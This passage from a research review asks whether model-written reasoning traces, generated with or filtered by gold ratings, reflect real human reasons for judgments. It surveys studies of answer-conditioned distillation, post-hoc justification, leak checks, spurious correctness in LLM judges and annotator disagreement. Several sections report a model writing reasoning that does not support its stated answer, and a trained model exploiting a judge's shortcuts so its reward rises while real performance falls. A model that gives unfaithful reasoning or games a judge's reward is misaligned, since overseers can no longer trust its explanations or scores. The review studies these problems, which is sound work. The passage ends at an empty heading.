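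More recent work in mathematics found the opposite. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares student models trained on reasoning that a generator wrote with and without access to the answer. Students trained on the answer-conditioned reasoning did worse on new problems. Their training examples were shorter than the answer-blind ones, but they wrote longer reasoning themselves, because they had never learned to derive an unknown answer and kept going without settling on one.

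Phan and colleagues had similar trouble on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When they initialized training with rationales from a prompt that included the answer, learning was slower and the final results were worse, so they left the answer out of the prompt.

The strength of the generator may explain the difference. A model that gets fewer than 1 in 100 sums right has almost no correct working to learn from, so even mediocre working produced with a hint is a big improvement. A strong generator can solve most problems without help, and showing it the answer replaces good derivations with worse ones. If so, hints for ratings would work best as they are used in STaR, where the model gets a hint only after it has failed. DeepSeek-R1 could rate each story sixteen times without the gold rating, and be shown the gold rating only if none of the sixteen matched it.

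### How a visible answer changes the reasoning

A model that knows the answer can ignore it until the last line. Phan and colleagues observed this in a guide, a model they trained to write rationales with the answer in view. They measured how far the guide's writing differed from that of the ordinary model, which didn't see the answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = average of log [ *q*(text | question, answer) / *p*(text | question) ]

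Here *q* is the guide's probability for a piece of text, *p* is the ordinary model's, and the average is over texts the guide writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A difference of one nat means the text is typically about 2.7 times as probable under the guide as under the ordinary model, and each further nat multiplies this ratio by about 2.7.

In one run, the divergence was 0.61 nats for everything before the final answer. This is a factor of 1.8 in probability over the whole passage, so the guide reasoned almost exactly as if it hadn't seen the answer. For the final answer, the divergence was 42.5 nats, a factor of about 3 billion billion. The guide wrote final answers that the ordinary model would practically never have given after the same reasoning.

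In one of their examples, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150 percent. The value rises to $200,000, so he makes a profit of $70,000. The guide took 150 percent of $80,000 to be the new value and calculated a loss of $10,000, but then gave 70,000 as its answer. The ordinary model made the same mistake in nearly the same words and answered −10,000.

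A filter that compares only final answers accepts the guide's rationale, because 70,000 is correct. The contradiction is easy to see here, but it would be much harder to see in a rating, because "vivid but hard to follow" could lead to a 2 or a 3. A generator could write reasoning that would normally lead it to a 3, then output the 2 given in its prompt, without any visible contradiction.

The two figures come from a single run of a training method that Phan and colleagues abandoned, so they don't indicate how often a model will copy an answer when researchers simply put it in the prompt. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought* describes a different habit, in which the model states the answer early and then writes reasoning that leads to it. It counts a chain of reasoning as answer-first if the correct answer appears in the first 20 percent. On a set of math problems given without the answers,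 student models trained on answer-conditioned reasoning produced answer-first outputs 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for those trained on answer-blind reasoning. So the habit carried over to problems where there was no answer to copy. The 36.5 percent figure also suggests that many early mentions are harmless.

A reader may decide within a paragraph that a story is a mess and find the reasons afterwards, so a reasoning trace that starts from the rating isn't obviously less human. It might resemble that reader's thinking more closely than a trace that carefully weighs merits and faults, though it could still be worse training data.

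A model's agreement with human ratings may not show whether its reasoning supports its conclusions. In *Leveraging LLM Reasoning Enhances Personalized Recommender Systems*, Tsai, Kraft and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict customers' ratings of Amazon products. A larger model, PaLM 2-M, wrote eight passages of reasoning for each case without being given the customer's rating. In one version of the training data, they kept every passage and attached the customer's true rating, even when the passage supported a different one. In another, they kept only the passages that reached the true rating.

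The students trained on the unfiltered data predicted the exact rating for 31 percent of beauty products and 35 percent of films and TV shows. With the strict filter, they predicted 28 and 32 percent correctly. A looser filter, which also kept passages whose predicted rating was one point off, gave 30 and 36 percent. Tsai and colleagues suspect that the strict filter removed too many examples. It probably removed about 60 percent, since PaLM 2-M predicted only 37 to 40 percent of test ratings correctly. The students were weak by current standards, and the comparison did not control for the amount of data. Still, training on reasoning with mismatched ratings did not obviously harm their predictions, so good predictions are poor evidence that the reasoning fits the rating.

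### Backward reasoning and justification

Starting from a known answer is often a legitimate way to find an argument. *CoTranslator* (2026) includes a rubric for distinguishing legitimate reasoning from shortcuts in written solutions. The rubric allows reasoning backward from facts given in the question, guessing an answer and then proving it, and comparing the result with the known answer after a full derivation. A shortcut means using the supplied answer to skip a step, to choose a method, or as the only candidate to check.

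Addition allows few shortcuts of this kind. Suppose the hint for 57 + 68 is 125. The first column gives 7 + 8 = 15, so the model writes 5 and carries 1, and the 5 matches the last digit of the hint. The second column gives 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, which matches the rest. Every line must agree with the hint, and anyone can check each line without it. Zelikman and colleagues note that a mistake in the working was very likely to produce a wrong total.

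An engagement rating of 2 constrains an explanation far less, because almost any story has enough faults to justify a 2 and enough merits to justify a 3. Under *CoTranslator*'s rubric, an explanation that considers only whether a 2 is defensible would count as checking only the supplied candidate. In practice, such an explanation would often go undetected, because the rubric requires visible evidence that the model relied on the supplied answer, and a list of the story's real faults doesn't provide that evidence.

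The kind of information the model receives also matters. When Liu and colleagues gave their reward model the correct solution to each problem, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6 percent. A model can use a correct solution in its critique, for example to point to the line where an answer goes wrong, but a human rating gives it only a verdict. There is usually no reference solution for how engaging a story is.

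A rating can still lead a model to a better reading. When DeepSeek V3.1 gave the story about the mysterious "gift" a 3, it judged the story fragmented overall but still counted the time shifts and ambiguous dialogue toward complexity. If it had been shown the human rating of 2, it might have examined these elements one by one and found that the story develops none of them. This would be a good kind of backward reasoning, because anyone can check the resulting observation against the text. When the disagreement comes from a difference in taste or a careless worker, the text contains nothing further for the model to find, and it can only produce a justification for the rating.

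The finished text may not show whether the model used the reasoning to reach its answer or wrote it to justify an answer it had been given, because the same words can do either. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a model to reason after the fact using the same written reasoning as for an ordinary model. It changes only the prompt, which contains the answer and asks for "plausible reasoning" to support it.

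### What deletion and re-checking catch

Deleting the rating from an explanation and having a second model predict the rating from the remaining text would catch most crude copying, such as the answer pasted onto the working about Josh's house. An argument slanted toward the rating from the start can still pass this check.

Tsai and colleagues used this kind of check in their system Rec-SAVER. They gave PaLM 2-M a customer's last 4 to 10 purchases, with the customer's ratings and reviews, then showed it a new product and the customer's rating of it, and asked it to explain that rating. They deleted every sentence of the explanation that mentioned "a rating of", "stars" or "scores", and had the same model predict the rating from the purchases, the product and the remaining explanation. They kept the explanations that led to a correct prediction as reference reasons.

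This check is easy to pass, because the model can sometimes predict the rating from the purchases alone. When given no explanation, PaLM 2-M predicted the rating correctly for 37 percent of beauty products and 40 percent of films and TV shows if it reasoned first, and for 23 and 29 percent if it didn't. An explanation that added nothing would pass roughly a quarter to two fifths of the time. The deletion rule is also crude. It would remove "the user gave it five stars" but keep "the user will love it", and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some leaks.

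Their human study evaluated these explanations only indirectly. Three annotators each read 100 passages of reasoning that PaLM 2-M had written without seeing the rating. In one passage, the model predicts that a customer who likes inspiring historical films will enjoy a film about Black airmen in the Second World War. The annotators gave the passages an average of 3.72 out of 5 for coherence and 2.80 for insight, and judged 63 percent of them free of made-up information.

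Tsai and colleagues then used four standard measures of text similarity to compare each passage with the reference reasons for the same case. Passages that were more similar to the references tended to have higher coherence scores, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.40. With unchecked references, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37. The check raised each correlation by only 0.03 to 0.08. With 100 passages, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.55, so improvements this small could easily be due to chance. The correlations with insight were weaker, between 0.02 and 0.25.

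The study therefore provides modest evidence that reasoning similar to the checked explanations is more coherent. It can't show that the explanations are true, because the annotators weren't the customers and could only judge whether a reason made sense.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) helps explain why deletion has limited value. It distinguishes three ways reasoning can depend on a known answer: the text may share words with the answer, the answer may influence each step as the model writes, and a reader may be able to recover the answer from the finished text. Instructing a model not to mention the answer reduced the shared words but increased the answer's influence on each step, because the model had to keep track of what it was avoiding. Models trained on the resulting text also performed worse.

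Deleting words afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues do, can't have this side effect, but it also can't undo the rating's influence on the model while it was writing. The second step of their check even favors one of the three kinds of dependence, because it keeps exactly those explanations from which another model can recover the rating. This is reasonable, since a sound argument also makes its conclusion easy to recover, but it means that the check can't separate sound arguments from slanted ones.

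The paper's remedy, which reduced all three kinds of dependence, is to have the model write an abstract outline of the reasoning and then use it to guide the full text. For ratings, a generator could select which features of a story to examine before it is given the gold rating. It would then have to report on the plot and the characters even if they didn't support a rating of 2.

Giving the generator false ratings would test the check directly. For the genie story, which readers gave a 2, the generator could explain both that rating and a false rating of 3. Both explanations would then go through the same deletion and re-checking. If explanations of false ratings passed nearly as often as explanations of true ones, passing would show only that the generator can justify whatever rating it receives. The second model would have to read the explanations without the story, because otherwise it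 might favor the true rating based on its own reading.

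## Comparisons with reasons that people wrote

A direct test of whether a model's reasons resemble people's requires human judgments that come with people's own reasons. Three papers from January and February 2026 used a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers and explained their choice in writing. Models often made the same choice as the people but gave different reasons.

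### Preferences with written reasons

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built this collection, HelpSteer3, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and describe it in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. HelpSteer3 succeeds HelpSteer2, the source of the chatbot ratings that Zhang and colleagues used. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They justified each choice in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words). They could look up facts online but not ask a language model. NVIDIA published 40,476 of these comparisons, each with scores and reasons from up to three annotators.

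For each pair, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points. The collection therefore leaves out the cases on which people disagreed most. The filter that Zhang and colleagues applied to their ratings has the same effect.

The annotators also followed guidelines that a model doesn't normally receive. When comparing code, for example, they had to consider whether a program had enough comments. If a model's reasoning never mentions missing comments, that may be because the model wasn't given this instruction rather than because of how it evaluates code.

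### Right choices with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write a critique before they choose an answer. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model chose answer A for the sensible reason that it listed several connected causes, and wrote that both answers were factually correct. The human critique also favored A, but because B contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on a weak king.

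To find out how often this happens, they had a grader model compare critiques on part of HelpSteer3:

1. Extract the key arguments from each critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human critique names a fatal error, count only that error.
2. Match a model's argument with a human one if both make the same point for or against the same answer.
3. Compute precision, the share of the model's arguments that have a match, and recall, the share of the human arguments that have one. Combine them into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

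If an annotator gives one argument and the model gives the same argument plus two others, recall is 1, precision is 1/3, and F1 is 0.5. When Wang, Wang and colleagues use the score for training, they count a critique as sound only if its F1 is above 0.5, so this critique would fail even though it contains everything the annotator wrote.

When a model's choice agreed with people's, its critique was flawed in 26.1 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, where the grader compared each model's working with a reference solution, right answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to lucky guesses between only two options.

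When a model made the wrong choice, its critique was almost always flawed too, so discarding wrong choices would lose hardly any good critiques. But this result partly follows from how the critiques were measured. A model that prefers the other answer will mostly argue for that answer, and those arguments can't match the reasons a person wrote for the opposite choice.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much filtering by preference improves the reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same choice as people on 82.1 percent of the HelpSteer3 comparisons. If 73.9 percent of those matching choices had sound critiques and none of the other choices did, then 61 percent of all its critiques were sound. Keeping only the critiques that led to the same choice as people would raise this share to 74 percent. The filter can't do better because 54 percent of the flawed critiques also led to the same choice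 as people, which is close to the rate expected by chance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the grading on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades matched their labels for 92 percent of the critiques when it could compare each one with the human critique. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could be between about 81 and 97 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own critiques, which may have raised its score.

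In the same check, the grader also judged whether the model's critique was correct without seeing the human critique. Agreement with the labels fell to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49 percent for GPT-5 mini and 27 percent for GPT-4o mini. Researchers who have only ratings have no human critiques to give the grader, so asking another model to pick out the bad traces is unlikely to work well unless that model is much stronger.

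### Counting the reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke the written reasons into separate points and counted how many of them a model finds. They call the result rationale consistency and measure it as follows:

1. Have GPT-5 turn the annotators' comments on a pair of answers into a checklist of specific faults, without duplicates, vague remarks or contradictions. Keep only checklists with three to seven points.
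2. Ask the model under test for its five most important reasons, followed by its choice.
3. Have a grader model score how fully each human point appears among these reasons, from 0 to 1. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times.
4. Divide the total score by the number of human points, and average over all pairs.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The annotators preferred answer B, though they noted that it left out the idea of playing in advance. They faulted answer A for leaving out the name, using hashtags and going over the limit.

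OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The reasons from o3 included the length, the missing name and the missing idea, so it scored 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. But o3-mini scored zero. Its reasons included B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters, which o3-mini did not check.

Across 1,000 pairs, o3 and o3-mini agreed with people's choices about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower than o3's. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40 percent of the points that people made. In the printed examples, results vary widely for DeepSeek-R1, one of the generators that Zhang and colleagues used. On a piece of fan fiction, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 found all three faults that people had noted, including a confusing dragon that shared its name with a known character. On a question about whether Margaret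 Thatcher hypnotized her ministers, DeepSeek-R1 praised the speculation that people had objected to and chose the wrong answer.

The 40 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would score. Each checklist combines three annotators' comments. If each annotator contributed one of three points, each annotator's own reasons would score only 33 percent against the full list. A model that scores 40 percent could therefore be as close to a typical annotator as annotators are to one another, or much further away.

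The checklists also omit praise. In the Thatcher example, one annotator liked that the better answer gave accurate information about the career of Geoffrey Howe, a former minister. The checklist includes only the other answer's three faults, so a model that gave this annotator's reason would get no credit for it. The measure is better for testing whether a model notices the faults a group of people noticed than whether it reasons like any one of them.

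The choice of grader seems to matter little here, since a Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues also had a different group of annotators compare 207 pairs of creative texts, such as essays, film reviews and fiction. The models ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first.

They call a right choice made for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training because it has other goals and expects to pursue them later. These experiments don't test for hidden goals or an intention to deceive. When o3-mini praises emoji instead of counting characters, it is taking a shortcut, and nothing suggests that it noticed the faults and concealed them.

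### Spurious correctness in one of the generators

Spurious correctness is a clearer term for the same problem, from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It is the share of right choices whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. *R-Align* measures it for gpt-oss-120b, the other generator that Zhang and colleagues used. For each HelpSteer3 comparison, Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into one explanation, identified the deciding factors, and checked whether the tested model's reasons included them. The table shows some of the results on HelpSteer3.

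| Model | Right choices | Spurious correctness | Right choice with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
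| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

All seven models made the right choice about equally often, but their reasons differed a great deal. More than a third of the right choices by gpt-oss-120b came with reasons that didn't match the annotators'. If its wrong choices never had matching reasons, keeping only its right choices would improve the share of matching explanations from 47 to 62 percent, but the other 38 percent would still give different reasons than the annotators did.

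Stronger models generally had lower rates. Lai and colleagues write that reasoning models also do markedly better. This was true of the GPT-5, Claude and small Qwen models they tested, but DeepSeek V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three of their benchmarks, so a longer trace isn't necessarily closer to people's reasons.

The three papers evaluated reasons from models no newer than late 2025. Given the trend, the best current models may well match human reasons more often. But Zhang and colleagues took their traces from older models, and researchers who need full traces often have to use open models, which lag behind the best closed ones.

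### Why the same model gets different rates

Wang, Wang and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26.1 percent of its correct choices, while Lai and colleagues reported 12.4 percent. Both groups used HelpSteer3, but they defined a match with the human-written reasons differently.

| | Wang, Wang and colleagues | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
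| Human reasons | Key arguments from the human critiques | Checklist of faults from merged comments | One explanation from merged comments |
| Requirement for a match | Enough overlap in both directions | Separate credit for each point | The decisive factors appear |
| Effect of extra reasons | They lower the score | None, but only five reasons allowed | None, unless invented or contradictory |
| Main grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 235B | Gemini 3 Pro |

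The treatment of extra reasons could explain much of the gap. A critique that names the decisive fault and adds three minor arguments of its own would pass Lai and colleagues' evaluation but might fail Wang, Wang and colleagues'. None of the three papers includes a comparison that separates this effect from those of the grader and the reference.

Gemini 3 Pro has a spurious correctness of only 5.6 percent, yet no model in the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues recovered much more than 40 percent of the human points. The strictness of the measure also explains this difference, because naming the decisive fault is much easier than finding every fault that any of three people noticed.

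The 5.6 percent may be unreliable, however, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and graded its own answers against them. On another benchmark, PPE-Preference, its spurious correctness was only 1.6 percent, although it made the right choice 62.7 percent of the time, less often than any of the other large models. That benchmark has no written reasons, so Lai and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Pro the human preference and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better. This is label-conditioned sampling, so the low rate mainly shows that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning matches its own justifications.

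Lai and colleagues had people check 53 of the grader's verdicts on HelpSteer3, and the two sets of verdicts agreed well (F1 score of 0.90). All 53 were about explanations by Qwen3-14B, so they can't be used to test whether Gemini 3 Pro grades its own explanations too leniently.

They also acknowledge that several valid arguments can lead to the same preference, but argue that the right reasons must be fairly objective because the strongest models rarely fail the test. However, a strong language model wrote the references, and other strong models may share its tendencies, as the findings of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence, although all three papers report that models can agree on choices and differ widely in their reasons.

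### Training on choices alone

The filter that produces inferred traces selects them only by their final rating. Two of the papers tested how a model's reasons change when reinforcement learning rewards only the right choice, and when it also rewards a good match with the reference reasons.

| Model and test | Before training | Reward for choices only | Reward for choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
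| *Human points recovered (higher is better)* | | | |
| Qwen3, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| *Spurious correctness (lower is better)* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

The first two rows come from Wang, Liu and colleagues and the last two from Lai and colleagues. Rewarding only the choice made the reasons worse in three of the four rows and hardly changed them in the fourth. In the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Many of the models' remarks became vague, for example that one answer was "more detailed".

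Zhang and colleagues filter their traces once and train a model to imitate the ones they keep, so the effect on their models is probably milder than in long reinforcement learning. But STaR and similar methods repeat the filtering after each round of training. Over several rounds, traces that reach the right rating through generalities could replace those that reach it by examining the text.

Rewarding a model for matching human reasons raised its rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25 to 37 percent. On creative writing, which is closer to rating stories, it gained only 1.4 points over the untrained model. The model seems to have learned mostly what annotators look for in chatbot answers, and little of this carried over to essays and fiction.

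Human reasons also improved the models' choices. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with verifiable answers, the larger model of Wang, Liu and colleagues reached 82.0 percent accuracy, compared with 75.7 percent for a model trained on choices alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain. Their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6 percent over seven benchmarks without human critiques and 63.4 percent with them. They list the second average as 64.8 percent, but the seven scores in their table give 63.4.

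This is good evidence that written reasons contain information that preferences lack, and it suggests another way to make up for missing reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on 164,062 comparisons, of which only 36,255 had human critiques. For the rest, they trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and kept updating it as the judge changed. In a smaller test where half the comparisons had human critiques, this worked about as well as having human critiques for all of them. Someone who collected written reasons for a few hundred stories could train a similar model to select inferred traces that are likely to match what a person would write. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that such a model may fail for groups of people with different preferences.

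### Judges that train other models

Whether a judge's reasons matter depends partly on how it is used. A shortcut that matches human judgments may be good enough if the judge only scores existing stories, but if researchers use the judge to train another model, that model can learn to exploit the shortcut.

Lai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to write answers that a judge would prefer to a reference answer. One judge was Qwen3-14B and the other was RRM-32B, a specialized model. The judges made the right choice on HelpSteer3 almost equally often (74.1 and 74.7 percent), but spurious correctness was 40.0 percent for Qwen3-14B and 59.0 percent for RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily under both judges. On separate tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

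Across all seven judges, the average performance of the trained models had a correlation of 0.37 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with how often the judge made the right choice for reasons that matched the ones people wrote. This difference depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six judges, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations work out to 0.81 and 0.90. Matching reasons may still be the better predictor, but we can't tell by how much from six or seven judges, most of which are versions of the same two models.

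### From preferences to ratings

None of these experiments tested inferred traces for ratings on a five-level scale, where the results could be better or worse. A trace is less likely to match by chance with five levels than with two answers, so in this respect a filter on ratings should be stricter.

But it is also more likely to reject good traces. A critique that contains all of an annotator's arguments against answer A will rarely end by choosing A, but a trace with the right reasons can easily miss a rating by one level. The finding that wrong outcomes almost always come with flawed reasons therefore probably doesn't hold for these near misses.

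Many of the faults in HelpSteer3 are also easy to verify, for example by counting the characters in an advertisement or looking up Geoffrey Howe. The reasons behind an engagement rating often concern the reader's own reaction, and these reasons may be much harder for models to match.

### Whether people can report their own reasons

All of these comparisons treat the written reason as the true one, but psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably explain their own judgments. The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one gave the position as a reason, and when Nisbett and Wilson asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected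 their choice.

Another of their studies is even closer to rating stories. Students read a disturbing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with certain passages removed for some of them. Removing the passages had no detectable effect on the emotional impact the students reported. But students who had read the passages said the passages had increased the impact. Others, who only guessed how the passages would affect a reader, gave much the same answers.

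Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments using common beliefs about what plausibly causes such judgments. Language models learn from much text that expresses these beliefs, so a model could reproduce the reasons people write without identifying what actually influenced them. A mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean the model was wrong either, because it might have identified a real influence that the annotator hadn't noticed.

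Other psychologists have defended some kinds of self-report. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between saying one's thoughts aloud during a task and explaining afterwards why one did something. They argued that people can usually say their thoughts aloud accurately, as long as they only voice what they are already thinking. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies and found that thinking aloud in this way hardly affects how well people perform, but having to explain their thinking does.

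HelpSteer3's annotators, like those of He and colleagues, had to justify their choices, and such justifications are the less reliable kind of report. HelpSteer3 also limited them to 50 words, which left room for only part of what an annotator had considered. Having to give reasons may change the judgment itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes annotators more careful. But it also means that such reasons may be a poor guide to the thinking of HANNA's workers, who did not have to give any.

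The Updike study suggests a test that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Researchers could smooth out the scene changes in one copy of the genie story, give another copy a proper ending, and have new readers rate both versions and the original. If engagement rose only in the version with smoother scene changes, a trace in which the scene changes caused the low ratings would be a better account than one in which the ending did, even if no reader had mentioned either.

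## Several raters behind one rating

A gold rating usually combines the scores of several people, so an inferred trace that ends in that rating may not match the reasoning of any of them. A perfect account of one rater's reasons would explain only that rater's score.

### How several scores become one

Zhang and colleagues use the published score for the essays and chatbot answers. For the other datasets, they filter for disagreement by removing items whose scores have a standard deviation above 1.0, then take the median of three scores. The filter keeps 54 percent of the ratings for HANNA, 88 percent for the summaries and 35 percent for the translations.

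The paper leaves open exactly how strict this filter is. The main text drops items whose standard deviation "exceeds 1.0", while the appendix keeps those below 1.0. The paper also doesn't specify whether it uses the population or sample standard deviation. For scores of 2, 3 and 4, the population formula gives 0.82, which passes both rules, but the sample formula gives exactly 1.0, which passes the main text's rule and fails the appendix's.

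These details affect how much agreement a surviving item shows. If three raters chose at random from five levels, 52 percent of items would survive under the most lenient reading and 23 percent under the strictest. HANNA's 54 percent would be barely above chance under the lenient reading and well above it under the strictest.

Suppose three readers give a story 2, 3 and 4 for engagement, and the item is kept. The gold rating is 3, which only the second reader gave. The first reader may have lost the thread when the scenes changed, the second may have thought the vivid images made up for the confusion, and the third may have enjoyed the strangeness. At best, a trace that ends in 3 describes the second reader's reasoning. Some of the generator's sixteen traces may end in 2 or 4 and describe the other readers' reasoning well, but the filter rejects them. A published average may even be a score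 that no rater gave, as when 2, 2 and 5 average to 3.

People can give the same score for different reasons, as with the praise and the complaints that annotators wrote about the Margaret Thatcher answers. Even when scores are unanimous, a single trace could give one person's reason and miss everyone else's.

### What the filter leaves out

The filter also applies to the test items, so about two thirds of the translation data go untested. A rater that agrees well with people on the tested third might do much worse on the rest, and readers could not tell from the published figures.

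The filter also removes the items most useful for teaching a model how readers' standards differ. If one reader gives a surreal story a 1 and another gives it a 5, their reasons would probably show what each values in a story, but the method produces no trace for either rating.

Whether this is a serious loss depends on why people disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes a family of models in which each item has one true label and disagreement is error. Taking the median rests on a similar assumption. But *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier analyses which found that most disagreement comes from systematic causes, such as ambiguity, rather than from carelessness. The standard deviation can't separate the two, so filtering by it removes a story rated 1, 2 and 5 whether the 5 came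 from a misplaced click or from someone who loves surreal fiction.

### Explaining every label that people chose

Research on natural language inference suggests a way to keep the disagreement. In this task, people decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or is "neutral", meaning it does neither. For example, one text attributes most of a rise in labor productivity growth to investment in information technology, and the statement attributes it to investment in the financial sector. One annotator wrote that the cause was technology and not finance, which supports "contradiction", but also that we don't know whether one kind of investment is part of the other, which supports "neutral".

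*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few explained judgments can help a model predict how a large group would split. Each of the 341 items had four explained labels from expert linguists and 100 unexplained labels from crowdworkers. Mixtral and Llama 3 received each item as a multiple-choice question, with or without the experts' explanations. Each model's probabilities for the three options served as its estimate of the crowd's split.

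They measured the error of these estimates partly by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two splits equal. If the crowd split 60/30/10 and the model estimated 40/40/20, the distance would be 0.2. Guessing an even three-way split for every item gives an average distance of 0.350.

With both the experts' labels and their explanations, the distance fell from 0.340 to 0.239 for Mixtral and from 0.284 to 0.266 for Llama 3. Much of this drop came from the labels, since with the explanations alone the distance fell only to 0.295 for Mixtral and 0.281 for Llama 3.

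A smaller distance did not always make the estimates more useful. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the estimates and tested them on new items. The F1 score was 0.565 with Mixtral's estimates, 0.598 with Llama 3's, and 0.589 with the experts' own labels. The researchers suggest that Llama 3's estimates better reflected how the split varies from item to item, which an average distance can obscure.

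People wrote all the explanations in that study. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, replaced them with explanations from a model:

1. Give the model an item and one of the three labels, and ask for every explanation that could support the label. Repeat this for the other two labels.
2. For each label that a person chose, take one of the model's explanations for it, for example the longest. An item that people labelled "neutral" three times and "contradiction" once gets three explanations for "neutral" and one for "contradiction".
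3. Give the model the item with these explanations, and read off its estimate of the crowd's split.

The first step is label-conditioned sampling without the second-model check that Zhang and colleagues use. The table shows total variation distance (lower is better) and distance correlation (higher is better). Distance correlation measures whether items with similar splits in the crowd also have similar splits in the model's estimates.

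| Information given to the model | Distance, Llama 3 | Distance, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3 | Correlation, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item only | 0.284 | 0.289 | 0.689 | 0.703 |
| Experts' labels and explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.771 | 0.769 |
| Experts' labels, model's explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| One model explanation per possible label | 0.310 | 0.275 | 0.744 | 0.752 |

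The model's explanations worked almost exactly as well as the experts' own when the experts' labels guided them, but less well without those labels. Using one explanation for each possible label increased the distance for Llama 3, probably because it pushed the estimates toward an even split. Mixtral did not benefit in the same way as the other two models.

The content of the explanations also mattered. Llama 3's estimates became much worse when Chen, Peng and colleagues replaced the experts' explanations with ones that supported the same labels but came from other items. However, irrelevant explanations may mislead a model, so this test can't show how well the model would do with labels alone. The main comparisons in both studies don't include a prompt with only labels.

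The model's explanations matched the experts' in their effect on the estimates, but they differed moderately in wording and meaning and were less varied. On 100 items, the average similarity between two explanations of the same item was 0.428 for the experts' explanations and between 0.455 and 0.474 after model explanations had replaced some of them. An annotator checked 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for accuracy and relevance. The rejected explanations did slightly better on most measures than the approved ones. The differences are tiny, but there is no sign that better explanations lead to better estimates.

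These studies are therefore good evidence that model explanations can be useful when people disagree, but weak evidence that the explanations resemble human reasons. Neither study applied the method to ratings. Applying it to the story rated 2, 3 and 4 would mean keeping three explanations, one for each score.

### A trace for each rater

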